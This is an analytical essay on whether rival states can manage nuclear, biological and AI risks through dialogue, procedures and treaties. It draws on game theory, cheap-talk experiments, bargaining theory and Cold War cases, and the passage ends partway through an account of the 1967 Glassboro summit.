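# Dialogue, shared procedures and treaties between rival states on technologies that threaten human survival

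## The problem, and the case for solving it by dialogue

Existential technology risk is the chance that a technology causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example. The American and Soviet arsenals included more than 60,000 of them at their peak. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison (2023) recall that experts argued over whether an all-out war would kill everyone on earth. An engineered pathogen could do its damage without an arsenal, because a small group might build a virus that spreads before its carriers feel ill and then kills a large share of them. The fear with advanced AI is loss of control. A government might build a system into the command of its armed forces and then be unable to stop it from pursuing objectives that nobody gave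 it. Nobody has shown that such a virus or AI system would cause human extinction, and Kissinger and Allison admit that no one can yet answer such questions about AI with confidence.

In all three cases the harm would cross borders, and the states that lead in the technology are rivals. Each government's safety therefore depends partly on the conduct of a government it distrusts. One proposed answer is a dialogue-based order, in which rivals control the dangers mainly through continuous talks and mutual understanding, with few binding or inspected limits. This is part of the wider field of arms control, which covers any agreed restraint, whether tacit, political or legal, on how potential enemies make, hold or use weapons.

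Within a country, police and courts enforce rules on people who dislike each other, but no such authority stands above states. The most serious attempt to create one for a dangerous technology failed quickly. In 1946 President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations with a plan under which the United States would hand its atomic weapons to a UN authority and every country would give up making its own. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it. Kissinger and Allison think the plan failed because it required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and they expect a global body in control of AI to fail for the same reason. They also claim that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. That is a sweeping claim to rest on a few nuclear cases, though Britain and France fit it, since both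 built their own bombs despite American protection.

### Why restraint is dangerous for whoever goes first

Without an enforcer, a policy that benefits every state when all follow it can ruin a state that follows it alone. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt to explain this problem. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter would most like to share the stag. His second choice is to chase a rabbit while the others wait, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to wait at his post while someone else leaves. For states, the best outcome is mutual disarmament and the worst is being disarmed among armed neighbours.

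Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a hunter with one partner, and *p* is the chance that the partner stays. Staying is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so staying is better when *p* is above one half. If a hunter who gets nothing will starve, so that the worst outcome is worth −10 instead of 1, staying is better only when *p* is above 12/13, or about 92 per cent. The hunters want the stag as much as before, but each must now be almost certain that the other will stay before waiting for it.

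Jervis thought that this fear of being exploited did more than anything else to drive states apart, and the fear is greatest when weapons can destroy a country. Americans disagreed about how large the loss, the −10, would be if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first. Those who wanted a crash programme to build it argued that catastrophe would then be "all but certain", while their opponents believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead.

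Jervis also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation is harder than in the Stag Hunt. Each player would rather cheat a cooperative partner than cooperate in return, so the only rational move in a single round is to defect. Cooperation becomes possible if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely, because a player who cheats could lose the benefits of cooperation in later rounds.

States also face a security dilemma, which the hunters do not. One state's measures for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. Britain before 1914 needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. Officials can also overlook the option of cooperating. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan.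 It covered the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, but omitted the case in which neither did.

Jervis proposed changing the incentives. Cooperation is easiest when a state can survive being cheated but would suffer badly if cooperation collapsed. He thought mutual nuclear deterrence came close to this, because when neither side can protect itself, a modest amount of cheating does not decide a war. Kissinger and Allison say much the same about the Cold War, and they also ask whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents that kept it stable.

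### Three statements of the case for dialogue

Chinese diplomacy has a formula for agreement between states that distrust one another. At the Asian-African Conference in Bandung, Indonesia, in April 1955, several delegations attacked communism as a tyranny that subverted its neighbours. China's premier, Zhou Enlai (1955), replied in *Supplementary Speech of Premier Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session* that "we should seek common ground among us, while keeping our differences". He proposed that the conference first affirm what everyone wanted, above all an end to colonialism, without anyone having to give up their views. The delegates could then use the agreed points as a basis for understanding the rest. Zhou said he had kept his own grievances, over Taiwan and China's seat at the United Nations, off the agenda because they would have dragged the meeting into disputes it could not settle. He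 answered the charge of subversion by inviting the delegates to come to China and see for themselves.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Partners May Have Differences, But They Seek Common Ground* (2022), phrases the principle as "shelving differences". With either wording, Bandung was a fairly easy test of it. Zhou was speaking to countries that shared a colonial past, and in the same speech he accused the United States, which was not taking part, of creating the tension over Taiwan and openly subverting his government. Two rivals have no shared grievance against outsiders, so they need some other common ground, and the danger itself is what is usually proposed.

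The Palme Commission was an independent group on disarmament led by Sweden's former prime minister Olof Palme. The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions* reported that it had 17 members, including the former US secretary of state Cyrus Vance and Georgi Arbatov of the Soviet Central Committee. Presenting the group's report to the UN General Assembly, Palme (1982), in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, said that the members had asked what they had in common instead of trying to establish who was guilty of what.

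Their answer was "common security". The argument for it is that no number of nuclear weapons protects a country from nuclear attack, so military superiority cannot make a country safe. Safety has to come from cooperation with the opponent, since enemies "can survive only together". Each side should therefore accept parity. Only the parties themselves can decide what counts as parity, and only by negotiating, so a government that accepts the principle has committed itself to talks. Palme concluded from this that governments should stop making arms talks conditional on an adversary's behaviour elsewhere. Negotiations need continuity, he said, and "cannot be regarded as rewards for an adversary's good behavior".

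The most important premise is that both sides are vulnerable and will stay so. A government that hopes to escape its vulnerability, through a missile shield or a decisive lead in some new technology, has much less reason to accept parity. According to Kissinger and Allison, both superpowers tried to escape before they recognised that they could not. The Commission did not think that talk was enough. Its programme included treaties to ban nuclear tests and chemical weapons, and it addressed the problem of checking compliance.

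Kissinger and Allison applied the argument to AI in October 2023. They considered the United States and China the only two AI superpowers, and thought the two had a narrow window in which to set guidelines. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to meet privately and each explain how he assessed the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting the danger. An advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists would prepare the next round. This is a form of Track II dialogue, in which scientists, former officials and others who do not speak for their governments discuss official matters. Formal negotiations would come later, along with an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

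They started with talk for practical reasons. Governments could count missiles, but AI is essentially "conceptual" and its deployment is hard to observe. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the nuclear programmes. AI also moves too fast for the decades of negotiation that nuclear arms control took. They also had in mind the precedent of Washington and Moscow, which described to each other how they guarded their nuclear weapons because each worried that terrorists might steal a bomb from the other.

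The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* noted that the United States would be asking Beijing to help build a system of restraint while enforcing export controls, introduced in October 2022, that were aimed at China. The objection has force, but some agreement followed. In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's former national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the two countries' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to the talks that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The 2024 statement concerned one use of AI that both leaders could renounce without giving up much, so it is little evidence of whether rivals would accept limits that required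 a real sacrifice.

### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist with a long influence on the US Department of Defense, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control had never worked and never could, because its theorists ignored politics. His colleague Keith Payne explains the reasoning in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020). In this view, countries arm because of their political aims and their strategic culture, the habits of thought about war that their history has left them. Hostile states therefore refuse limits on the weapons that matter to those aims. Once the hostility fades, they want fewer weapons anyway, and a treaty adds little. The antagonism that creates the need for arms control is, in Gray's words, "the very reason why arms control must fail". He called it the arms control paradox that agreement is "either impossible or unimportant".

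The paradox counts against dialogue as well as treaties, since Gray also denied that negotiating could make enemies less hostile. Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) applies the point to Russia and China, which in his view want to overturn the order that Washington calls "stability". He favours regular communication but not negotiation, and he expects that more talk may only expose more disagreement. Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) adds that adversaries use negotiations to hold back American programmes while protecting their own. It was written after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. These restatements are less independent than they look, because Payne co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, which published all three, and wrote the foreword to Dodge's study.

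Better support for Gray comes from Jervis, who is outside Gray's school. In his later essay *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis judged that the arms control successes of the Gorbachev years owed less to technical or intellectual ingenuity than to change inside the Soviet Union. That is close to what Gray would predict.

Still, agreement between enemies is possible. The superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limited missile defences and promoted the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty while they were enemies. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states, although her count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. She argues that enemies can reach agreement when political upheaval in one state makes its intentions harder to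 read. A government that was sure its rival would cheat may then think a deal worth the risk, provided that it can monitor the rival closely. In her account, doubts on both sides in 1987 probably helped to produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

Gray's followers reply that signing a treaty proves nothing. Trachtenberg notes that the greatest Soviet build-up of large missiles able to strike American forces came after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The dispute is then about what an agreement is supposed to achieve, rather than whether rivals can reach one.

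### What arms control is for

The standard answer comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They define arms control, in terms Vaynman adopts, as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, to limit its scope and destructiveness if it comes, and to reduce the economic and political burden of preparing for it. Better relations are not among these aims, and two governments that detest each other can still gain from an arrangement that makes a surprise attack pointless. If striking first brings a great advantage and both sides expect war, even a peaceful government may attack first. Protecting both sides' forces from a first strike removes that reason to attack.

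The aims can conflict. A missile shield might save lives in a war, yet make war more likely by leading an opponent to fear for its ability to retaliate. Which aim comes first depends on what one thinks causes wars, and Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, sorts the field on that basis:

- People who blame arms industries and the militarist attitudes they foster want *disarmament*, to shrink the weapons and the interests behind them. Critics answer that this may dismantle the forces that deter an attack.
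- Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want *stability*: limits on those weapons, and freedom to keep the ones that strengthen defence or retaliation. The difficulty is that many weapons do not sort neatly into the two kinds.
- If the cause of war is aggressive states, the purpose becomes *advantage*, and a good agreement binds the dangerous state more tightly than the peaceful one. In the 1920s Britain and the United States held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own.

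Gray's followers mostly reason in the third way, so a treaty that left both superpowers equally exposed could look to them like a defeat. Palme hoped for eventual disarmament and offered parity as a first step, so he would have judged the same treaty by a different test. Such differences need not prevent agreement, because Maurer finds that successful agreements, including the 1972 missile-defence treaty, have usually served several purposes at once. But two governments can sign for incompatible reasons and discover this later.

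Rivals have a few instruments, which differ mainly in how much a government has to give up. Vaynman identifies the two main drawbacks of the last instrument in the table.

| Instrument | What it consists of | What it asks of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Meetings between leaders or officials, or Track II dialogue | Time and some candour; it keeps all its weapons and may change its mind |
| Procedures | Hotlines, advance notices and agreed steps for an emergency | Staff who answer, and prompt disclosure of events it might rather hide |
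| Political commitments | Public promises between governments that are not legally binding | Its reputation, if it breaks its word |
| Treaties | Legally binding rules | A lasting limit on its own forces or conduct |
| Verification | The means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement | Money for monitoring, and exposure of weaknesses that a rival could exploit |

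## What talk can tell a rival

Talking requires less of a government than any other instrument does, so a rival may learn little from it. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nothing compels him to honour it. Most of what governments tell each other about their intentions is cheap talk. It can still change what a rival does, but only in some situations.

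### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two states must each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race for a dangerous weapon or to hold back. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The games below differ only in what a state gets by racing alone.

| What the state does | Its payoff if the rival holds back | Its payoff if the rival races |
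|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 3 in the stag hunt, 5 in the prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 50 per cent expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If a conversation raises its estimate to 70 per cent, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it holds back, even though the weapons and the payoffs are the same as before.

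In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing, however likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and holding back is worth 4*p*. Holding back is worth more only if *p* is above 2, and a probability can't exceed 1. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. Assurances are therefore useless if the two play only once.

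Real governments have to judge their own payoffs. A government that expects a lead to make it permanently safe, or to let it dictate terms, is in the prisoner's dilemma. One that expects the lead to be brief, or fears that the weapon would endanger its owner too, is closer to the stag hunt. Each government knows its own expectations better than its rival does, so a rival that hears an assurance is trying to work out which kind of government is giving it.

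### Aumann's objection, and what happened in the laboratory

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that talk should fail even in the stag hunt. A state that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, so it wants the rival to hold back. A state that means to hold back wants the same thing, since it gets 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. Both will promise restraint, so a rival that hears the promise cannot tell which kind of state made it and should go on believing what it believed before.

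The objection depends on that difference between 3 and 2. If racing were worth the same whatever the rival did, a state that meant to race would have no reason to lie about its plans.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that people would cooperate anyway. A speaker who promises to cooperate and expects to be believed does best by keeping his word, because he then gets 4 instead of 3. Farrell and Rabin call such a promise self-committing. Both positions are consistent, and which is right depends on what people expect of each other, so economists tested them.

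In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and colleagues had pairs of people play a stag hunt for 22 rounds. Some pairs could not communicate, in others one player could announce a move, and in others both could. Aumann's objection did not apply to this game, because the safe move earned 800 points whatever the partner did.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested games to which the objection applies. He recruited 252 people at a university in Barcelona and had them play ten rounds, with anonymous partners reshuffled each round. When messages were allowed, one player in each pair announced a move by marking a slip of paper, and then both chose. In one version of the game, as in the example above, a player needed to be two-thirds sure of the partner. In the others, the threshold was five-sixths or seven-eighths.

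In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) ran both kinds of stag hunt with 160 people in Manchester. Both players announced their moves by computer, and each person played with ten different partners.

| Experiment | Who could send a message | Both cooperate, no messages | Both cooperate, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, no motive to lie | One player | 0% | 53% |
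| Cooper and colleagues, no motive to lie | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, no motive to lie | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Charness, motive to lie | One player | 16% | 86% |
| Clark and colleagues, motive to lie | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |

(The figures for Cooper and colleagues cover the last 11 rounds.)

In Barcelona, Aumann's prediction failed. Senders promised cooperation in 95 per cent of cases, and after such a promise both senders and receivers cooperated about 94 per cent of the time. The stricter thresholds made no noticeable difference.

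In the Manchester experiment, when players had a motive to lie, those who announced the cooperative move made it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when they had no such motive. Communication also raised the share of outcomes in which one player cooperated and the other did not, from 27 to 47 per cent. Talking made players trust each other more, but much of that added trust was misplaced. For states, such a mismatch leaves one exposed to an armed rival.

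Different payoffs do not explain why the two laboratories got different results, because Charness ran the Manchester game in Barcelona with messages from one side only, and both players cooperated 84 per cent of the time. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that people may take a handwritten slip more seriously than a computer message, or that the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other, but he does not choose between these explanations. Cheap talk increased cooperation in both places, but in Aumann's kind of game the increase was 70 percentage points in one and 13 in the other, which is a very wide range to base a policy on.

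Two less prominent results may matter more for arms races. In one treatment, Charness made senders choose their move before they wrote the message. Senders still promised cooperation 82 per cent of the time, but both players cooperated in only 38 per cent of cases. Nearly everyone cooperated in two of the six groups of players, while nearly everyone soon stopped cooperating in another two. His most cautious statistical test showed no significant difference between this treatment and having no messages. The economist Joseph Farrell had predicted that the order would matter, because someone who has already chosen can only be trying to influence the other player's choice. A government that opens talks when its weapons programme is already funded and under way looks more like these senders than like someone who talks before deciding.

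Clark and colleagues also tested a game in which nobody gained by lying. Players mostly acted on each other's announcements, but only 48.5 per cent of the announcements were cooperative, and play settled on the worse outcome. Two governments could likewise end up racing even if they believed each other completely, because each had honestly announced that it would race.

### Why conversation helps even when cheating pays

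Theory predicts that promises in a prisoner's dilemma are worthless, and they nearly were when Charness ran the game as a control in Barcelona. Senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time, but only about one in ten of them kept the promise, and both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 pairs.

People who meet in person behave very differently. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, recruited 334 people in Amsterdam to play a prisoner's dilemma once, for money. Mutual cooperation paid each player €8, mutual defection €4, and cheating a cooperative partner €12, with nothing for the victim. The researchers varied what happened before the choice:

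- With no meeting beforehand, 21 per cent of players cooperated.
- Ten seconds together in silence made little difference.
- After two minutes of conversation in which players could not make promises, 43 per cent cooperated.
- After two minutes of free conversation, 77 per cent did.

Most players who could make a promise did, and most of them kept it. He and colleagues attribute roughly 74 per cent of the total gain to players recognising what sort of person they were dealing with, and the rest to reluctance to break a promise. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We Can See Inside*, pooled the known experiments on this kind of recognition and confirmed that people can predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma after a brief meeting, even when the other person has a reason to deceive them.

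These results are consistent with the arithmetic of the prisoner's dilemma, because many people would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than cheat him for an extra €4. That preference turns a prisoner's dilemma in money into a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. Conversation helps two people with this preference identify each other.

Wider research on social dilemmas also shows that talk helps. In these situations, each person gains by not cooperating, but everyone loses if nobody cooperates. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments. Citing his work and a later review, He and colleagues report that being able to meet and talk raised cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined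 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment on behaviour. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 and written messages by only 0.46. That difference may partly explain why written promises failed in Barcelona while conversation worked in Amsterdam.

*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) is the largest review, covering 2,340 studies and almost 230,000 people. Of the nine features of a dilemma that it examined, communication and sanctions raised cooperation most. In the main regression in the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, communication appeared to help more when the players' interests conflicted more sharply, the opposite of what a comparison of the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma would suggest. That pattern was not statistically significant in two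 alternative versions of the analysis, so it is weak evidence, but it is still a reason not to assume that talk is useful only between friends.

### From students to governments

The reviews are less relevant to states than their size suggests. Jin and colleagues included only studies whose players were strangers, whereas rival governments have usually spent decades learning to distrust each other. The stakes were also tiny. In Barcelona people earned about ten dollars on average, and someone who would not lie to a fellow student for that amount might still feel a duty to lie for their country.

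I would expect the biggest loss in translation to come from recognition, which accounts for most of the effect in Amsterdam.

A president who judges another president correctly knows less about what the other side will do than a player who judges his partner correctly in a game, because ministers may overrule the other president and a successor may replace him. An official in the talks may also be sincere but not know what his own country's laboratories are doing.

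Some differences from the experiment favour governments, which have reputations and deal with each other repeatedly. Charness reshuffled partners so that nobody could build a reputation, and he points out that reputation may make coordination easier outside the laboratory.

The level of confidence a state needs is a harder problem. When the worst outcome is ruin, as in the earlier example of the starving hunter, a player should cooperate only if he is more than about 92 per cent sure of his partner. The promises in Barcelona, which players kept 94 per cent of the time, would just pass that test, but those in Manchester, kept 45 per cent of the time, would fall far short. The experiments are good evidence that words can move beliefs in the right direction, but they give no reliable estimate of how far words would move a government deciding whether to leave itself exposed.

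### Why governments hide what they know

Governments also bargain over territory, influence and the terms of any limit on weapons, which gives them further reasons to mislead. The standard account is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon asked what stops rational leaders from finding it.

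Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and the stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything. It expects 50 from a war (60 minus the cost) and its opponent expects 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose the stronger state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. It would rather fight than accept a share of less than 80 per cent. Its opponent still believes the stronger state's chance is 60 per cent and will concede no more than a 70 per cent share. They go to war, although both would have preferred an 85–15 split to war if the opponent had known the truth.

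If the stronger state tells its opponent about a secret weapon, the claim does not prove the weapon exists, because a state without one would also like its opponent to believe it had one. Fearon describes this as an information problem, in which states have private information about their strength and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. One of his cases is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders expected to win easily, while the Japanese thought their chances were about even. A Japanese envoy who told the Russians this would have sounded the same as one who was bluffing, and proving it would have meant revealing how Japan planned to win.

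States can exaggerate their strength to win concessions, or understate it so that a rival relaxes while they catch up. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's other explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Better information would not solve this problem, which *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on LessWrong, calls the greater danger in a race for superintelligence.

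### How much two governments can tell each other

Governments rarely have wholly opposed interests. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk between parties whose interests partly coincide becomes vaguer as those interests diverge, and beyond a certain point conveys nothing.

In a hypothetical accident, a pathogen escapes from a laboratory, and only the host government knows how serious the escape is on a scale from 0 to 100. At the outset, every value is equally likely. A neighbouring state must choose how strongly to respond. It wants its response to match the severity, while the host, worried about trade, always prefers a response 10 points below the severity. For each state, the harm grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it prefers.

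The host cannot simply report the number. If the neighbour took reports at face value, a host facing an accident of severity 60 would report 50. The neighbour would learn to add 10, the host would then report 40, and so on until the numbers meant nothing. The host can still credibly report whether the accident is "severe", meaning above 70, or "not severe", meaning below 70. The neighbour responds to "severe" with 85 and to "not severe" with 35, the middle of each range. A host facing a severity of exactly 70 would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no reason to lie. Hosts facing a higher or lower severity prefer the response that an honest report brings.

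If the two governments' preferences were only 2 points apart, the host could use five grades of severity instead of two. If they were more than 25 points apart, the neighbour would do best to ignore whatever the host told it.

The subject of a conversation matters as much as its tone. When a radar wrongly shows incoming missiles, two nuclear powers want almost the same thing, so a plain statement that no attack is under way can be very useful. Their interests diverge much more over who is ahead in a new weapon, and the same officials using the same telephone would convey far less about that.

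### Acts that a hostile government would not copy

A government that cannot convince a rival with words that its intentions are peaceful may be able to do so by giving something up. A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with hostile plans would have to give up too much to imitate it.

The two games show that making a sacrifice is not enough to prove a government is peaceful. Suppose both states are racing and getting 2 each, and a peaceful government (one with stag hunt payoffs) considers a gesture that would persuade its rival to hold back. If it works, the peaceful government goes from 2 to 4, a gain of 2. A hostile government with prisoner's dilemma payoffs could make the same gesture, race anyway and go from 2 to 5, a gain of 3, so it has more to gain from being trusted. If every government would lose the same amount by making the gesture, the hostile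 one will make it whenever the peaceful one will. To separate them, the gesture must take less than 2 from a peaceful government and more than 3 from a hostile one, which means destroying something that is mainly useful for aggression.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd published a model of reassurance in 2000. Two states that are unsure of each other's intentions play two rounds, and the outcome depends on how the stakes are divided between the rounds. If too little is at stake in the first round, a hostile state will cooperate in order to betray its partner later, so the other state learns nothing from its cooperation. If too much is at stake, even a peaceful state will not risk cooperating. Between these extremes, there can be a first step that only a peaceful state would take.

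Mikhail Gorbachev took such a step at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years. He asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them, and would also withdraw assault-landing units and river-crossing equipment. Western planners feared a sudden armoured attack across Germany, which would need these forces. Giving them up did less harm to a government that only wanted to defend itself than to one planning such an attack.

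Suppose a Western government thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Moscow was peaceful. A speech professing good intentions should not have changed that estimate, since either a peaceful or a hostile government could give one. If a peaceful government would make these cuts with a probability of 60 per cent and a hostile one with a probability of 20 per cent, the cuts should have raised the estimate to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75 per cent, which is above the two-thirds threshold in the stag hunt.

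The 20 per cent figure may be too low. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and a hostile government might also have cut its army to save money and rebuild later. If the chance of that was 50 per cent, the estimate should rise only to about 55 per cent, and the cautious choice would still be to race. Even with the cuts, the Warsaw Pact had far more tanks than NATO. President Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over, and the new administration spent months reviewing its policy. More persuasive evidence came later that year, when Gorbachev let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. A government bent on domination would have been very unlikely to do that just to save money.

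### When diplomatic statements are believed

Governments put a lot of effort into private diplomacy, which would be hard to explain if they could learn about each other only from actions that involve sacrifice or risk. Two political scientists have argued that making a statement can itself involve sacrifice or risk.

Anne Sartori argues that a state caught bluffing will have trouble being believed in the next dispute. It therefore has a reason to admit when an issue is not worth fighting over, and to save its credibility for the issues that are. Its threats are informative because it does not make them in every dispute. This works only if the state expects to need its credibility later. A government that thought one successful deception would give it a permanent lead would have little reason to protect its reputation, and some people expect advanced AI to provide that kind of lead.

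Robert Trager argues that a threat made in private is evidence that a state cares about an issue, because the threat can provoke the other side into arming, looking for allies or striking first. A state that did not care much about the issue would not want to run that risk.

Both arguments were developed mainly to explain threats, and Trager's is harder to apply to reassurance. A threat is dangerous to make because it alarms the other side, whereas an assurance calms it, which is what a government planning to cheat would want. By the same reasoning, a government's most believable statement in talks about a dangerous technology may be an embarrassing one, such as an admission that its own safeguards have failed. A rival could exploit the admission, so a government has little reason to invent it.

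## How long contact changes what scientists, officials and leaders believe

In the games of the last section, each government knew what it wanted and could use talk only to tell its rival what that was. Supporters of dialogue often claim that years of contact can also change what a government wants, because its idea of its own interest depends on what it believes about the danger. Leaders who believe that a missile shield will save their country want to build one. If they come to believe that it would provoke an attack, they may prefer a treaty against it, even if they trust their rival no more than before.

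### How experts' ideas become policy

Haas (1992) calls a group of experts who can change what officials believe an epistemic community. Its members share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a preferred policy. Officials turn to them when a problem is too technical to understand and its outcome depends on what other states do. The experts explain causes and effects, and officials use that explanation to work out what their country should want. Experts who gain posts in ministries and international secretariats can make the view last. If two governments accept the same explanation, they may arrive at compatible policies.

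Haas focuses on knowledge of physical and social processes rather than guesses about another government's intentions. This partly avoids the problem that rivals have little reason to believe each other's statements. A physicist who says that decoys can fool an interceptor can show his calculation, and a foreign colleague can check it without trusting him.

Haas does not claim that experts override power. One contributor to the issue, John Ikenberry, studied the economic settlement after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas away from political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research is limited to single case studies of groups of scientists. That makes it hard to know how often such groups try and fail.

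*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) applied the idea to nuclear arms control. No two countries had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders relied on theories and models rather than experience. An American community of strategists and scientists supplied these. The community consisted of several factions that shared some common ground against their rivals. Around 1960, many in this community attended a seminar run by Harvard and MIT, whose members included Schelling, Halperin, Kissinger and the biochemist Paul Doty.

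A hypothetical example illustrates their argument against anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each, and a surprise attack would destroy 80 per cent of the victim's. The victim could still fire back with 200. Now one state builds interceptors that can stop 200 warheads. In a full attack by the other state, 800 of the 1,000 would still get through. But if the state with interceptors strikes first, it can stop everything the victim has left. Both sides know this, so in a crisis both have more reason to fear a first strike. To be sure of landing 200 warheads in retaliation again, the other state needs 400 to survive, so it has to double its arsenal to 2,000.

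In *Let's Argue!*, Risse (2000) describes how arguing might change a government's views. People who bargain hold their interests fixed, whereas people who argue accept that they may be wrong about the facts or even about their own interests. He expects arguing to be more likely when governments are unsure what they want and know little about their situation.

Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*, found that diplomats nearly always mix arguing and bargaining. A bargainer only has to judge whether the other side's threat or offer is credible. In an argument, both sides appeal to something outside themselves, such as scientific evidence or an earlier treaty. Even diplomats who only wanted to win had to give reasons and appear open to better ones, and in several cases powerful states moved towards the arguments of weaker ones. Ulbert and her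 colleagues warn that diplomats can give reasons constantly without those reasons changing the result. They suggest comparing the reasons each side gives for an agreement, since matching reasons make it more likely that persuasion occurred, while different reasons probably mean the agreement was a compromise.

### Missile defence, from Pugwash to the 1972 treaty

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 as meetings of leading scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and non-aligned countries. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. The conferences also led to smaller meetings, where much of the persuasion took place. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) stresses the role of a US-Soviet study group that Doty led on the American side from 1962 to 1975.

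In 1964 American scientists told their Soviet colleagues that a missile shield would fail against a determined attacker and would set off an arms race, and they proposed a treaty. According to the magazine Physics Today, two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government. According to Rani's case study of Pugwash, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, the head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings. Two Americans who knew him at both times credited the meetings with the change.

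The scientists on the American side had good access to their government. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists four past and present presidential science advisers among those who discussed missile defence with President Johnson and his military chiefs. That June, Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States made the case to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defences.

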